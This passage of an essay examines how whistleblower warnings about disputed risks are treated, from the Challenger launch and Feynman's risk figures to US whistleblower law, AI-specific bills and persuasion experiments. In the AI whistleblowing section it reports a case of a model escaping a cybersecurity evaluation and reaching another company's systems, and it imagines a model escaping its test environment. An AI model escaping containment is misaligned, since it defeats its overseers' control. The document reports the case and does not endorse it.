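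Feynman found past experience more persuasive. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. Managers objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that NASA used "engineering judgment" for crewed flights instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman asked why, in that case, management's figure differed so much from the engineers' judgment.

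The engineers also disagreed among themselves. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while those at Marshall put it at 1 in 300. An outsider who asked only the manufacturer's engineers would have been much less worried.

NASA flew the shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. If the chance of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of exactly two losses is about 24%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the probability is less than one in a million. The record is therefore more than 200,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, a far clearer result than reactors have produced in thousands of years of operation. It doesn't show that the engineers were right about every part, since a piece of foam striking the wing caused the loss of *Columbia*.

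In January 1986 the flight record was much less useful for judging the risk. Even if each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 would all return safely.

### From the odds to who knew

The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, began its hearings on 6 February. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how the hearings began collaboratively but became harshly adversarial once the commission learned of the teleconference, which NASA had not told it about.

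Much of the questioning then turned to who had told whom. General Donald Kutyna, a commission member, told Mulloy that if he himself had argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. The chairman, William Rogers, asked Moore, Aldrich and two other officials whether they had known before the launch that Thiokol had objected. All four said no, an answer that television viewers could understand without knowing anything about rubber.

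The Rogers Commission concluded that the people who decided to launch would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts. Several officials said the same about themselves, but it would have been hard for them to say otherwise after seven people had died.

The focus on withheld warnings also drew attention away from the dispute over how large the risk was. In August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA headquarters on every earlier case of O-ring damage in these joints, while recommending that the shuttle keep flying. The commission thought this briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. Headquarters didn't know what the engineers had said the night before the launch, but it knew that the seals were eroding and had accepted the risk.

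### Misconduct or routine

The commission's report made the managers look ruthless. They were under schedule pressure, seemed to have broken safety rules, and kept bad news from their superiors. The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose the case in 1986 as an example of organisational misconduct. It looked like the work of "amoral, calculating managers", she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. After years in the archives, she decided that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct.

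Vaughan changed her mind when she found that several supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. Mulloy, for example, had put a "launch constraint" on the boosters in July 1985 and then waived it for six flights in a row. The commission took this as ignoring a ban on launching. According to Vaughan, a constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed document that recorded the result.

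Vaughan called the longer process the "normalization of deviance". Engineers found unexpected damage, analysed it, and decided that the risk was acceptable. The next flight came back safely, so they treated that amount of damage as normal and judged later damage against it. The engineers who opposed the last launch had written many of the earlier analyses, and Vaughan says that until the teleconference Boisjoly had agreed that the risk was acceptable.

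Vaughan also thought that the organisation's structure hid the danger without anyone intending it. After the cold flight in January 1985, managers reviewed an 18-page analysis that mentioned temperature. The version that reached the top review was one page long and didn't mention it. Vaughan points out that NASA routinely cut day-long arguments down to ten minutes for its senior officials, so the omission might not have been suppression.

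She is less convincing about the warnings. She argues that Boisjoly's readers would not have found the word "catastrophe" in his 1985 memo alarming, because it was a standard category that NASA applied to more than 700 shuttle parts. But he also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which wasn't bureaucratic language. Her account also explains the years of accepting erosion better than it explains Mulloy's silence the night before the launch, after his contractor had advised against launching and then reversed itself.

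If the misconduct reading is right, the case is close to hiding an internal estimate, since managers knew that experts considered the launch too dangerous and kept this from the people deciding whether to launch. On Vaughan's reading, the managers also didn't pass this information on, but they sincerely thought the matter was closed, so "concealment" is too strong. Feynman left open whether the 1 in 100,000 figure reflected concealment or sincere belief. In a passage reproduced by Laboratorium (2003), he suggested that managers may have believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. NASA's failure to tell the commission about the teleconference looks more like concealment than anything that happened before the launch.

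The lawsuits didn't settle the matter. Boisjoly sued Thiokol for billions of dollars, partly on behalf of the government, which he alleged the company had defrauded. The Justice Department didn't find enough basis to join the fraud case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Won’t Join Thiokol Suit*, and a federal judge dismissed his suits in 1988.

### If *Challenger* had come home

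People remember Boisjoly's warning because the shuttle was lost, so it is weak evidence of how often such warnings are right. The commission traced the history of one joint in detail, but nobody searched as thoroughly for engineers who had worried about the other 700 or so parts in the same risk category, or for objections before launches that went well. Without a count of those warnings, an outsider can't tell whether one like Boisjoly's precedes a disaster one time in five or one time in 500.

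The outcome also affects how people judge Boisjoly, who gave the warning. AmericaSpace's *A Catastrophe of the Highest Order* (2012) notes that some saw him as a noble whistleblower, while others blamed him for not pushing his case hard enough. He had never taken his concerns to the public before the launch. If the seals had held, neither group would have had much to say about him.

If the chance of failure was 13%, the joint would have held about seven times out of eight. The evidence and the argument the night before would have been the same, but Boisjoly would have looked like an engineer who nearly delayed a launch for no reason. The next chart of launch temperatures would have shown a successful flight at 31°F, the coldest yet.

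## How the law treats hidden wrongdoing and disputed danger

Employees like Boisjoly give warnings before anyone knows whether they are right. Whistleblower laws mostly stop employers from punishing staff for certain kinds of report, so a court has to decide whether a report qualified when the employee made it. In the United States, an employee who reports a broken rule usually has an easier case than one who reports a danger that her superiors think is small.

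### Five kinds of report

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects US federal employees who disclose information that they reasonably believe is evidence of a breach of a law or regulation, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement, grossly wasteful spending, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if a disinterested observer with the same facts could have reached the same conclusion.

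*Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (2010), a guide from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides these cases, explains that mismanagement has to be "gross" and a danger has to be "substantial and specific" for a report to qualify for protection, but a violation of a regulation can be fairly minor. An Air Force employee reported that a faulty device was exposing him and his co-workers to toxic sandblasting dust. Because a workplace safety regulation applied, he could qualify by reporting a violation, whether or not the danger was substantial and specific. The Board concedes that such distinctions may frustrate someone who just wants to stop people from getting hurt.

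For some years, the courts also held that to "disclose" something means to reveal what was hidden. An employee who repeated publicly known information, or complained about misconduct only to the person responsible, usually got no protection. These rulings nearly made concealment a requirement for every kind of report. Congress overturned them in 2012.

### When reasonable people can disagree

John White oversaw off-duty education at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. In 1992 he told his superiors that new standards for the colleges teaching there were academically unsound and too burdensome. The Air Force lost confidence in his support for the programme and moved him to another job at the same pay. He litigated for more than a decade and lost in 2004 at the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the Board's decisions (*White v. Department of the Air Force*).

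The court held that a lawful policy counts as gross mismanagement only if the agency's error is "not debatable among reasonable people". White knew of 22 critical letters from 13 institutions, but at least 50 institutions took part in the programme, so the letters didn't show broad agreement. A 1995 Air Force report found the programme's benefits insignificant compared with its costs, and the Air Force had dropped the programme by 1996, but the court said this didn't put the error beyond debate in 1992. White's lawyer conceded that reasonable people could disagree.

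The government wanted an even stricter rule, under which criticism of a lawful policy would almost never be protected. The Federal Circuit rejected that rule because agencies sometimes keep a bad policy out of inertia or because officials won't admit a mistake. An employee doesn't have to show that everyone agrees with her.

Still, White's test excludes disputed risk judgments almost by definition. The test doesn't apply to violations of law. The Act therefore protects an employee who reasonably believes that her agency broke a regulation, even if it is debatable whether it did, but not one who makes an equally debatable claim that a lawful policy is a bad mistake.

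### Teresa Chambers and the danger test

Teresa Chambers was chief of the US Park Police, which patrols federal parks and some major roads. In 2003, after the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for her force, she told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staffer how this would affect safety. Her department put her on leave and removed her in July 2004. The Board applied White's test and decided that she had only expressed a policy disagreement.

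In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit found that the Board had used the wrong test. The statute lists danger separately from gross mismanagement, and White's case had concerned only mismanagement. Chambers had criticised a budget decision, but she might also have revealed a danger that resulted from it. The judges understood the Board's difficulty, since almost any decision about police funding could be said to create some risk, but they thought Congress had not meant to treat all such dangers as matters of policy. The Board had dismissed her remarks as "personal opinions", much as the NSPE's ethics board dismissed the respirator engineer's worry. The court answered that opinions about a policy's consequences could disclose a danger.

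To show where the line falls, the judges quoted a 1978 Senate report. In the report's examples, the law protects a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who says in general terms that the agency isn't doing enough. Unlike the employee, the engineer has identified a particular system and what is wrong with it. His colleagues might well disagree with him, as GE's managers disagreed with the three engineers who criticised its core sprays, so Congress apparently meant to protect some disputed risk judgments.

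The court named three factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific:

- **Likelihood.** A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not qualify.
- **Timing.** Harm in the immediate or near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
- **Severity.** The worse the potential consequences, the more substantial the danger.

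Likelihood and timing determine how specific the danger is, and severity determines how substantial it is. In 2010 the court applied these factors and decided that Chambers's statement qualified. She had said that two officers were patrolling the Baltimore-Washington Parkway instead of the recommended four, and that accidents had increased. The Board ordered her reinstatement in January 2011, six and a half years after her removal.

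The Merit Systems Protection Board describes two other decisions that are harder to square with each other.

| What the employee reported | What harm depended on | Did the report qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Half the recommended officers on a parkway | Ordinary driving, and accidents had already increased | Yes |
| A luggage scanner that missed explosives 10% of the time | Somebody trying to get a bomb onto an airliner | Yes |
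| Security guards carrying six shotgun shells instead of 25 | Somebody attacking the guards | No |

The scanner and the shells both mattered only if somebody attacked. The Board called the danger to the guards speculative. In the scanner case, however, it cited the catastrophic consequences and treated the government's extensive screening as evidence that the threat was likely and imminent. An employee therefore seems to have a better chance if the authorities already treat the danger as serious.

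The 2012 amendment also dealt with policy disputes. Its wording, quoted in a later Federal Circuit opinion on FindLaw, excludes communications about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority" unless the employee reasonably believes that she is revealing a violation of law, a substantial and specific danger, or one of the Act's other kinds of wrongdoing. An agency therefore can't defeat a warning of danger just by showing that the danger came from a lawful policy, but the employee still has to satisfy the Chambers factors.

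### A catastrophe within ten years

If a researcher at a federal agency reports a 20% chance that advanced AI will kill most people within ten years, her report easily satisfies the severity factor.

By her estimate, the danger is not improbable either. Spread evenly over the decade, her figure comes to about 2.2% a year, more than 400 times the official 1975 estimate for a core melt at a single reactor. But a court would ask whether a disinterested observer could reasonably share her belief, and experts disagree widely about such figures. If the danger depends on abilities that no existing model has, a judge might well call the conditions speculative. She could reply, as in the scanner case, that governments and AI companies already take precautions against catastrophe.

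Timing is a bigger problem, because ten years is not the near future. The court in Chambers cited an earlier ruling that a danger "only potentially arising in the future" doesn't qualify.

Her warning is weakest on specificity. The Board has refused to protect reports of an "ill-defined peril" that involves no particular person, place or thing, and she hasn't identified a model, a fault or a chain of events. Doubts about how likely the harm is and when it would happen also count against specificity. Severity counts only towards substantiality, so on a strict reading even a risk of human extinction would not make up for a vague account of how it might happen.

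This differs greatly from the expected-loss calculation a town might use for a chlorine tank. A staff shortage that will almost certainly cause two road deaths next year fits the Chambers factors well, but a 1% yearly chance of killing 10,000 people fits them badly, even though it amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. The law's approach is defensible because almost anybody can describe a remote catastrophe, and a distant danger usually leaves time for other remedies. It is much harder to defend if the precautions would take years to build or the harm would be irreversible.

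The researcher would do better to report that a particular model has twice escaped its test environment, and that the agency plans to connect it to the internet on Monday. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a real case in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had spotted the weakness beforehand could have named the model, the test and the fault. But such a report would reveal little about the chance of extinction within a decade, which may be her main worry.

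### Laws written for AI companies

Most AI insiders work for private companies, so the Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't cover them. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal protections for private-sector workers generally apply only to reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that most states protect only reports of illegality. AI company staff complained about these limits in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. Other dangerous industries have exceptions. The Department of Energy (2025), for instance, applies the "substantial and specific danger" standard to employees of its contractors.

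California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A data centre engineer who happens to find an alarming memo would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

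The employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve one of a few kinds of event, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

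Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold and prefer the federal wording, which has no minimum number of deaths. They are right that SB 53 excludes a danger to 30 people. But someone warning of extinction would easily meet the threshold, and would find it about as hard to be specific enough under either law.

The second ground is that the company has violated SB 53 itself. This ground most helps insiders who have documents. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An employee can therefore now report some broken commitments and concealed facts as violations without proving how large the danger is. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but SB 53 doesn't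 protect her if she goes to a newspaper.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The Act does not itself protect employees from retaliation, but the state's general labour law already protects those who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Once the Act takes effect, that protection will also cover employees who report violations of it.

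Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The directive also lets a worker go public in some circumstances, for example if the authorities fail to act on her report or she reasonably believes the public interest is in imminent danger. She has to report a breach, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so she could argue that weak precautions are a breach. Officials would then have to decide whether the precautions were good enough.

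U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May of that year, and it went to committee. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither had become law by late August, when Sayidali and colleagues described the amendment as the protections' best chance of a vote.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, examine Grassley's bill. It covers current and former employees and contractors who report to Congress, a regulator, law enforcement or a suitable superior. An employee could report a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employer who retaliated might have to reinstate her and pay double her lost wages.

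For dangers, however, the bill refers to a company's "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues fear that the employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that companies could use almost any response as a defence. The manager in the respirator case, who said a design team was still looking into the valve, would have had such a defence. Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to protect people who go public when reporting has failed or the danger is imminent, which it currently doesn't do.

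The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July 2026, would set federal safety rules for AI developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill has no section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers, although a June draft of a broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had one.

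The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public confidentially report a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over one. Officials would have to review these reports when they came from companies, but not when they came from the public. Only large developers could use a separate channel for reporting catastrophic risks that have not yet led to an incident. An employee who thought a model would probably escape would therefore have no dedicated channel for reporting this before it happened.

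The bill could also weaken California's protections. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill's clause overriding state law is aimed at statutes such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The clause covers transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and doesn't mention retaliation. But if California could no longer enforce its transparency rules, employees would have fewer violations to report.

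In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing another bill that would make companies show they take reasonable precautions, according to Rozen (2026) in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws.

| Law or bill | Concealed fact or hidden estimate | Broken undertaking | Disputed risk judgment |
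|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Yes, if it made a statement about catastrophic risk misleading | Yes, for a large developer's published framework | Only a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| New York law | Yes, if it shows a violation or a qualifying danger | Yes, if it breaks a law | Only a substantial and specific danger |
| EU rules (in force) | Yes, if it shows a breach of the AI Act | Yes, if it breaches the AI Act | Only if weak precautions amount to a breach |
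| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes, if it shows a federal violation or a qualifying danger | Yes, if it breaks federal law | Only a substantial and specific danger that the company handled badly |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No protection against retaliation | No protection against retaliation | No protection against retaliation |

Retaliation law also offers limited help to someone who has already resigned and wants to warn the public. She has no job left to protect, and her main worry may be a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement.

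### From "too dangerous" to "misleading"

An insider who can't show a specific danger may still show that her employer misled investors. Securities law covers false and misleading statements on any subject that matters to investors, so she doesn't need a statute about AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a case with penalties above $1 million. Its rules also forbid companies to obstruct reports to the agency, and insiders relied on those rules in a 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements with staff.

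A company might answer that "our models are safe" is only an opinion. The Supreme Court dealt with this defence in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still create liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if it contains a false fact. It can also mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

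For instance, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful could mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had told it the opposite. But it doesn't have to disclose every doubt. The Court thought investors wouldn't be misled if a company left out one junior lawyer's objection to a practice that six senior colleagues had approved.

Suppose an AI company tells investors that it believes the risk of catastrophe from its models is very low. That statement probably isn't misleading just because one researcher privately puts the risk at 20%. But it could well be if the company never assessed the risk, or its safety team had concluded that the risk was high. *Omnicare* therefore helps people who reveal a hidden internal estimate, but does little for a lone dissenter. The tobacco companies' defence that they had offered honest opinions failed for a similar reason.

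A researcher whose main concern is that her employer is reckless therefore has a legal reason to look for a misleading statement. It is hard to tell how often this shapes what insiders say, since many may sincerely believe the company lied. Recasting the dispute this way also has drawbacks. Winning shows only that the company misled investors, perhaps about a small risk. If she loses, the public may think a court rejected her warning about the danger, even though the judge never considered it. She also has to accuse colleagues of deceit when she may think they are honestly mistaken.

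### Disagreeing without an accusation

Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can formally disagree with the agency without claiming that anyone broke a rule or hid anything. An employee files a differing professional opinion, in which she explains the agency's position, why she disagrees, and what could happen if the agency is wrong. The review panel usually has three members, one chosen from names she suggests. A senior manager then decides, and she can appeal.

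Michael Peck, the agency's former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that because of new findings about nearby earthquake faults, the reactors should shut down until their owner showed they could withstand the shaking. The agency rejected his opinion and his appeal in 2014 but later released the documents, so outside engineers could read both sides.

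The agency judges challenges to its own position, which is an obvious weakness of the procedure. A panel might share the assumption the dissenter is disputing, just as the staff in the 1970s agreed that outdated simulators were not a problem. Even so, specialists have to answer her technical argument, whereas a court in a retaliation case mainly decides whether she was entitled to make it.

AI companies have no general duty to offer anything like this. SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it, but only for reports that qualify under the law. The independent verifiers proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* might come closer. They would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are adequate, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and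 they could interview staff. A dissenting researcher could then put her case to somebody whose job is to assess the risk, but the bill wouldn't stop her employer from firing her for it.

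## Experiments and campaigns on what persuades people

No published experiment seems to compare an insider who reveals what a company hid with one who disputes how large a risk is, while keeping everything else the same. The evidence on which of them the public finds more convincing is therefore indirect, coming from studies of used cars, job interviews and classified memos, from an anti-smoking campaign, and from polls about AI.

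Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by writing four versions of a news story about the same chlorine tank. In two versions, the insider would say that the managers hid a danger, and in the other two, that they honestly underestimated it. One version of each kind would include a document, such as a test sheet or the engineer's corrosion measurements. This would separate the effect of the accusation from the effect of the document, since real cases usually involve both. Readers would say how likely they think a disaster is, how angry they are with the company, and whether they want the government to step in. If answers on an 11-point scale typically vary by about 2.5 points, the researchers would need roughly 400 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference.

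### Who is speaking, and why

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment that Wood had run with the psychologists Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or make gradual changes and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river.

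The researchers varied the lawyer's background and his audience. Some participants learned that he had earlier been close to environmental groups, which suggested a "knowledge bias", meaning that he might sincerely hold a one-sided view. Some learned that he was speaking to environmentalists and to business people who depended on tourism, which suggested a "reporting bias", meaning that he might be telling them what they wanted to hear. Either suspicion made the speech less persuasive, but only a suspected reporting bias made him seem insincere. He was more convincing when his background or audience gave him a reason to say the opposite.

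An employee who calls her company's product safe invites suspicion of reporting bias because the company pays her. An employee who resigns and calls the product dangerous mostly escapes that suspicion, but people may still think she has a knowledge bias. A researcher who has spent years looking for ways AI could go wrong may seem as sincere and as one-sided as the environmentalist lawyer.

An internal document could do better on both counts. Its author wasn't writing for the public, and if he worked for the company he had little reason to exaggerate the danger. That is an extrapolation, since the participants never saw a document. They also had no strong opinions about the river beforehand. Wood suggested that people might think a speaker with no obvious motive is biased if his position is too far from their own. Someone who finds the idea of AI killing everyone absurd might decide that an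 insider who predicts it is a crank.

In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) measured how expertise and bias combine. In their first four experiments, 121 students at the University of Illinois put prices on hypothetical used cars. Each student judged 293 combinations of evidence, which included the "blue book" value, a standard guide price, and estimates from people who had inspected and driven the car for half an hour. An inspector could be an ordinary driver, someone who had taken a few repair classes or an expert mechanic, and could be a friend of the buyer, of the seller or of neither.

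The students' answers fitted a weighted average fairly well:

value = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂)

Each s is the price suggested by one of three pieces of information: the student's initial impression, the blue book value and the inspector's estimate. Each w is the weight that students gave that piece. Expertise mostly increased the weight of an estimate, while bias changed the price students took it to suggest. When judging a fair price, they treated a $500 estimate from a friend of the seller as about $459, and the same estimate from a friend of the buyer as about $538.

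The table applies the fitted weights to a car with a blue book value of $450 that an inspector says is worth $600.

| Who says $600 | Fair price if the inspector is an ordinary driver | Fair price if the inspector is an expert mechanic |
|---|---|---|
| A friend of the buyer | $520 | $577 |
| Neither side's friend | $499 | $569 |
| A friend of the seller | $493 | $527 |

The buyer's friend has a reason to talk the price down, so people take a high estimate from him more seriously. The gap between the two friends is larger when they are experts, at $50 for mechanics compared with $27 for ordinary drivers.

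An insider who warns about her own employer's product is much like the buyer's friend who says the car is worth more. Birnbaum and Stegner drew this comparison but didn't test it. They suggested that a scientist employed by a utility with nuclear reactors might change more minds by calling reactors unsafe than an unbiased scientist would.

This advantage should help an insider whether she reveals what a company hid or disputes how large a risk is. But she could lose it if her audience comes to see her as a campaigner, and they would then discount her claims more because of her expertise. The three GE engineers risked this when they resigned to work for a ballot measure against new reactors.

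The inspectors' price figures also ranged only from $300 to $700, whereas the risk estimates from the corrosion engineer and her managers differ by a factor of 10,000. Someone who takes the ordinary average of the two estimates gets about 1 in 200, which is close to the engineer's view, while someone who averages them in powers of ten gets 1 in 10,000. The experiments don't show whether people would use either method or just pick a side.

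Whistleblowers seem to lose some credibility by staying anonymous. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (2020) reports an online experiment in which investigators judged simulated online exchanges between an investigator and a whistleblower. They found anonymous whistleblowers less credible than named ones. This loss probably matters less for an insider who has a document.

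### Whether secret information seems better

A leaked memo may appeal to people partly because it was secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested this in three experiments about American foreign policy.

*Secret Information Is More Trusted* quotes researchers who had participants read two real government papers from 1995. The papers, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, disagreed on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. The researchers told participants that one paper, chosen at random, had once been classified and that the other had always been public. Most participants thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned, whichever one it was.

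In Richey (2013), *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, participants rated the quality of the secret information at an average of 7.46 on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 6.93 for the public information. The effect was small, about half a point or 5% of the length of the scale.

The participants may not have made a mistake. In a comment on Richey's article, Dick Heuer argued that preferring secret information is a bias only if secret information is no more likely to be right. Another commenter replied that secrecy could be a useful clue that becomes misleading when officials classify too much. Similarly, if a company stamps every document "confidential", readers can't use the stamp to judge whether a leaked one is important.

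These experiments partly resemble the exposure of a hidden document, because a paper that "had been classified" has come out, much like a leaked memo. But nobody accused the government of lying, and participants rated the quality of the paper, not the size of a danger. The results suggest that a warning might seem slightly more credible if it appears in a secret memo, even if the same claim is available in a published article.

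Secrecy can help the employer too. In their third experiment, Travers and colleagues found that people thought better of others' decisions when those were based on secret information. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on related behaviour by governments, and argues that remarks by unnamed officials can raise support for military force because people infer that the policy is succeeding. An AI company that says its confidential tests are reassuring might benefit in the same way, even though nobody outside the company can check them.

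The public's tolerance for secrecy depends on the reason for it. In a survey experiment on international negotiations, *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* found that people generally disliked secret talks. They were more accepting if the talks involved sensitive information or if secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less accepting if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. So a company could probably defend withholding the details of a dangerous vulnerability, but it would have more trouble if a leaked email showed that it withheld a safety study to avoid bad press.

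### Dishonesty and error

People also react differently to a company that lied and a company that got something wrong. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues studied this difference in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004). Participants watched a videotaped job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous job. In one version, the applicant was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, and in the other, of breaking them on purpose. The applicant then either apologised or denied the accusation.

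An apology repaired more trust than a denial when the accusation was about competence, but a denial repaired more when it was about integrity. The researchers attributed this to how people interpret a single bad act. A competent accountant can make a mistake, so admitting one isn't very damaging. But people assume that honest accountants don't cheat, so admitting to cheating once suggests a dishonest character.

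A calculation shows why this could be sensible. Suppose that honest companies hide a serious danger 1% of the time and dishonest ones 50%, while careful companies badly underestimate a risk 20% of the time and careless ones 50%. Proof that a company hid a danger then multiplies the odds that it is dishonest by 50, while proof that it badly underestimated a risk multiplies the odds that it is careless by only 2.5.

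Birnbaum and Stegner mention earlier experiments with similar results, in which participants judged how moral a person was. Someone who had done one very bad deed never seemed to be rated as highly as someone who had done only good ones, no matter how many good deeds they had also done.

Kim and colleagues also found that trust recovered better when the accused had apologised and later evidence showed guilt, or had denied the accusation and later evidence showed innocence. A company accused of concealment therefore has a strong reason to deny it, and a document that exposes the concealment does the most harm after a denial. The cigarette companies were in this position when reporters could compare their internal papers with their executives' sworn testimony.

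A company accused only of underestimating a risk can respond more easily, by saying that the dissenter raises a serious point and that it is studying the matter. The company is then admitting to uncertainty, or at worst to a mistake, and the experiment suggests that people forgive mistakes fairly readily. The manager in the respirator case gave roughly this answer.

However, the experiment was about one job applicant, and people may judge a corporation differently. It also measured trust in the accused, not belief in a danger. Someone who learns that a chemical company lied about a valve on a tank should rely less on its other safety claims, and so may think the danger is greater. But she could be furious about the lie and still think the tank is safe.

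### When experts disagree

A dissenting expert also faces a public that has to make sense of the disagreement itself. In *Public Perceptions of Expert Disagreement* (2017), Dieckmann and colleagues asked Americans why experts disagree. The possible reasons included bias, incompetence and the complexity of the subject. People with less education and weaker numerical skills tended to blame incompetence more, while people with more of both were more inclined to see the world as complicated and hard to predict.

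People may respond to a warning differently depending on which of these explanations they accept. A resident who blames incompetence may conclude that neither the corrosion engineer nor her managers know what they are doing. One who blames bias will ask who has more to gain, and may side with the engineer because she has nothing to gain from a false alarm. One who thinks corrosion is simply hard to predict may decide that both figures are reasonable and wait for better data. The study recorded people's explanations but did not randomly assign them, so it can't show that any of them causes people to accept or reject a warning.

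An insider might also lose credibility by admitting how uncertain she is. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), using five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were.

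People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Vague verbal statements, such as that a figure could be somewhat higher or lower, caused most of the fall. Numerical ranges reduced trust less. The corrosion engineer might therefore do better to give the range she considers plausible, say from 1 in 30 to 1 in 300, than to say that the risk is "around one in a hundred, but very uncertain".

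This is encouraging for dissenters only up to a point. The participants read a figure and a margin of error from a single source that no one disputed, whereas an insider who gives a range has an employer telling the public that the whole range is wrong. A range of a few percentage points in a migration statistic is also much easier to accept than a dispute over whether a disaster will happen once in a century or once in a million years.

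### The "truth" campaign

The best field evidence on exposing an industry's deceit comes from "truth", an American anti-smoking campaign aimed at teenagers. It grew out of the tobacco disclosures and the lawsuits that followed. The American Legacy Foundation, funded by the companies' 1998 settlement with the states, launched it nationally in 2000. Its ads told teenagers that cigarette companies had hidden the truth and were manipulating them. In one, young people piled up body bags outside Philip Morris's headquarters.

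Farrelly and colleagues first evaluated the campaign in *Getting to the Truth* (2002). They compared telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds conducted before the launch and ten months after. Teenagers who had seen "truth" advertisements held more negative attitudes to tobacco. Those who had seen Philip Morris's rival campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", generally didn't, and were more open to smoking.

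That comparison isn't a clean test of exposing deceit against ordinary health advice, because the campaigns also differed in style and sponsor, and teenagers had good reason to find a cigarette company's advice about smoking odd. Teenagers who already disliked tobacco may also have been more likely to remember the "truth" advertisements.

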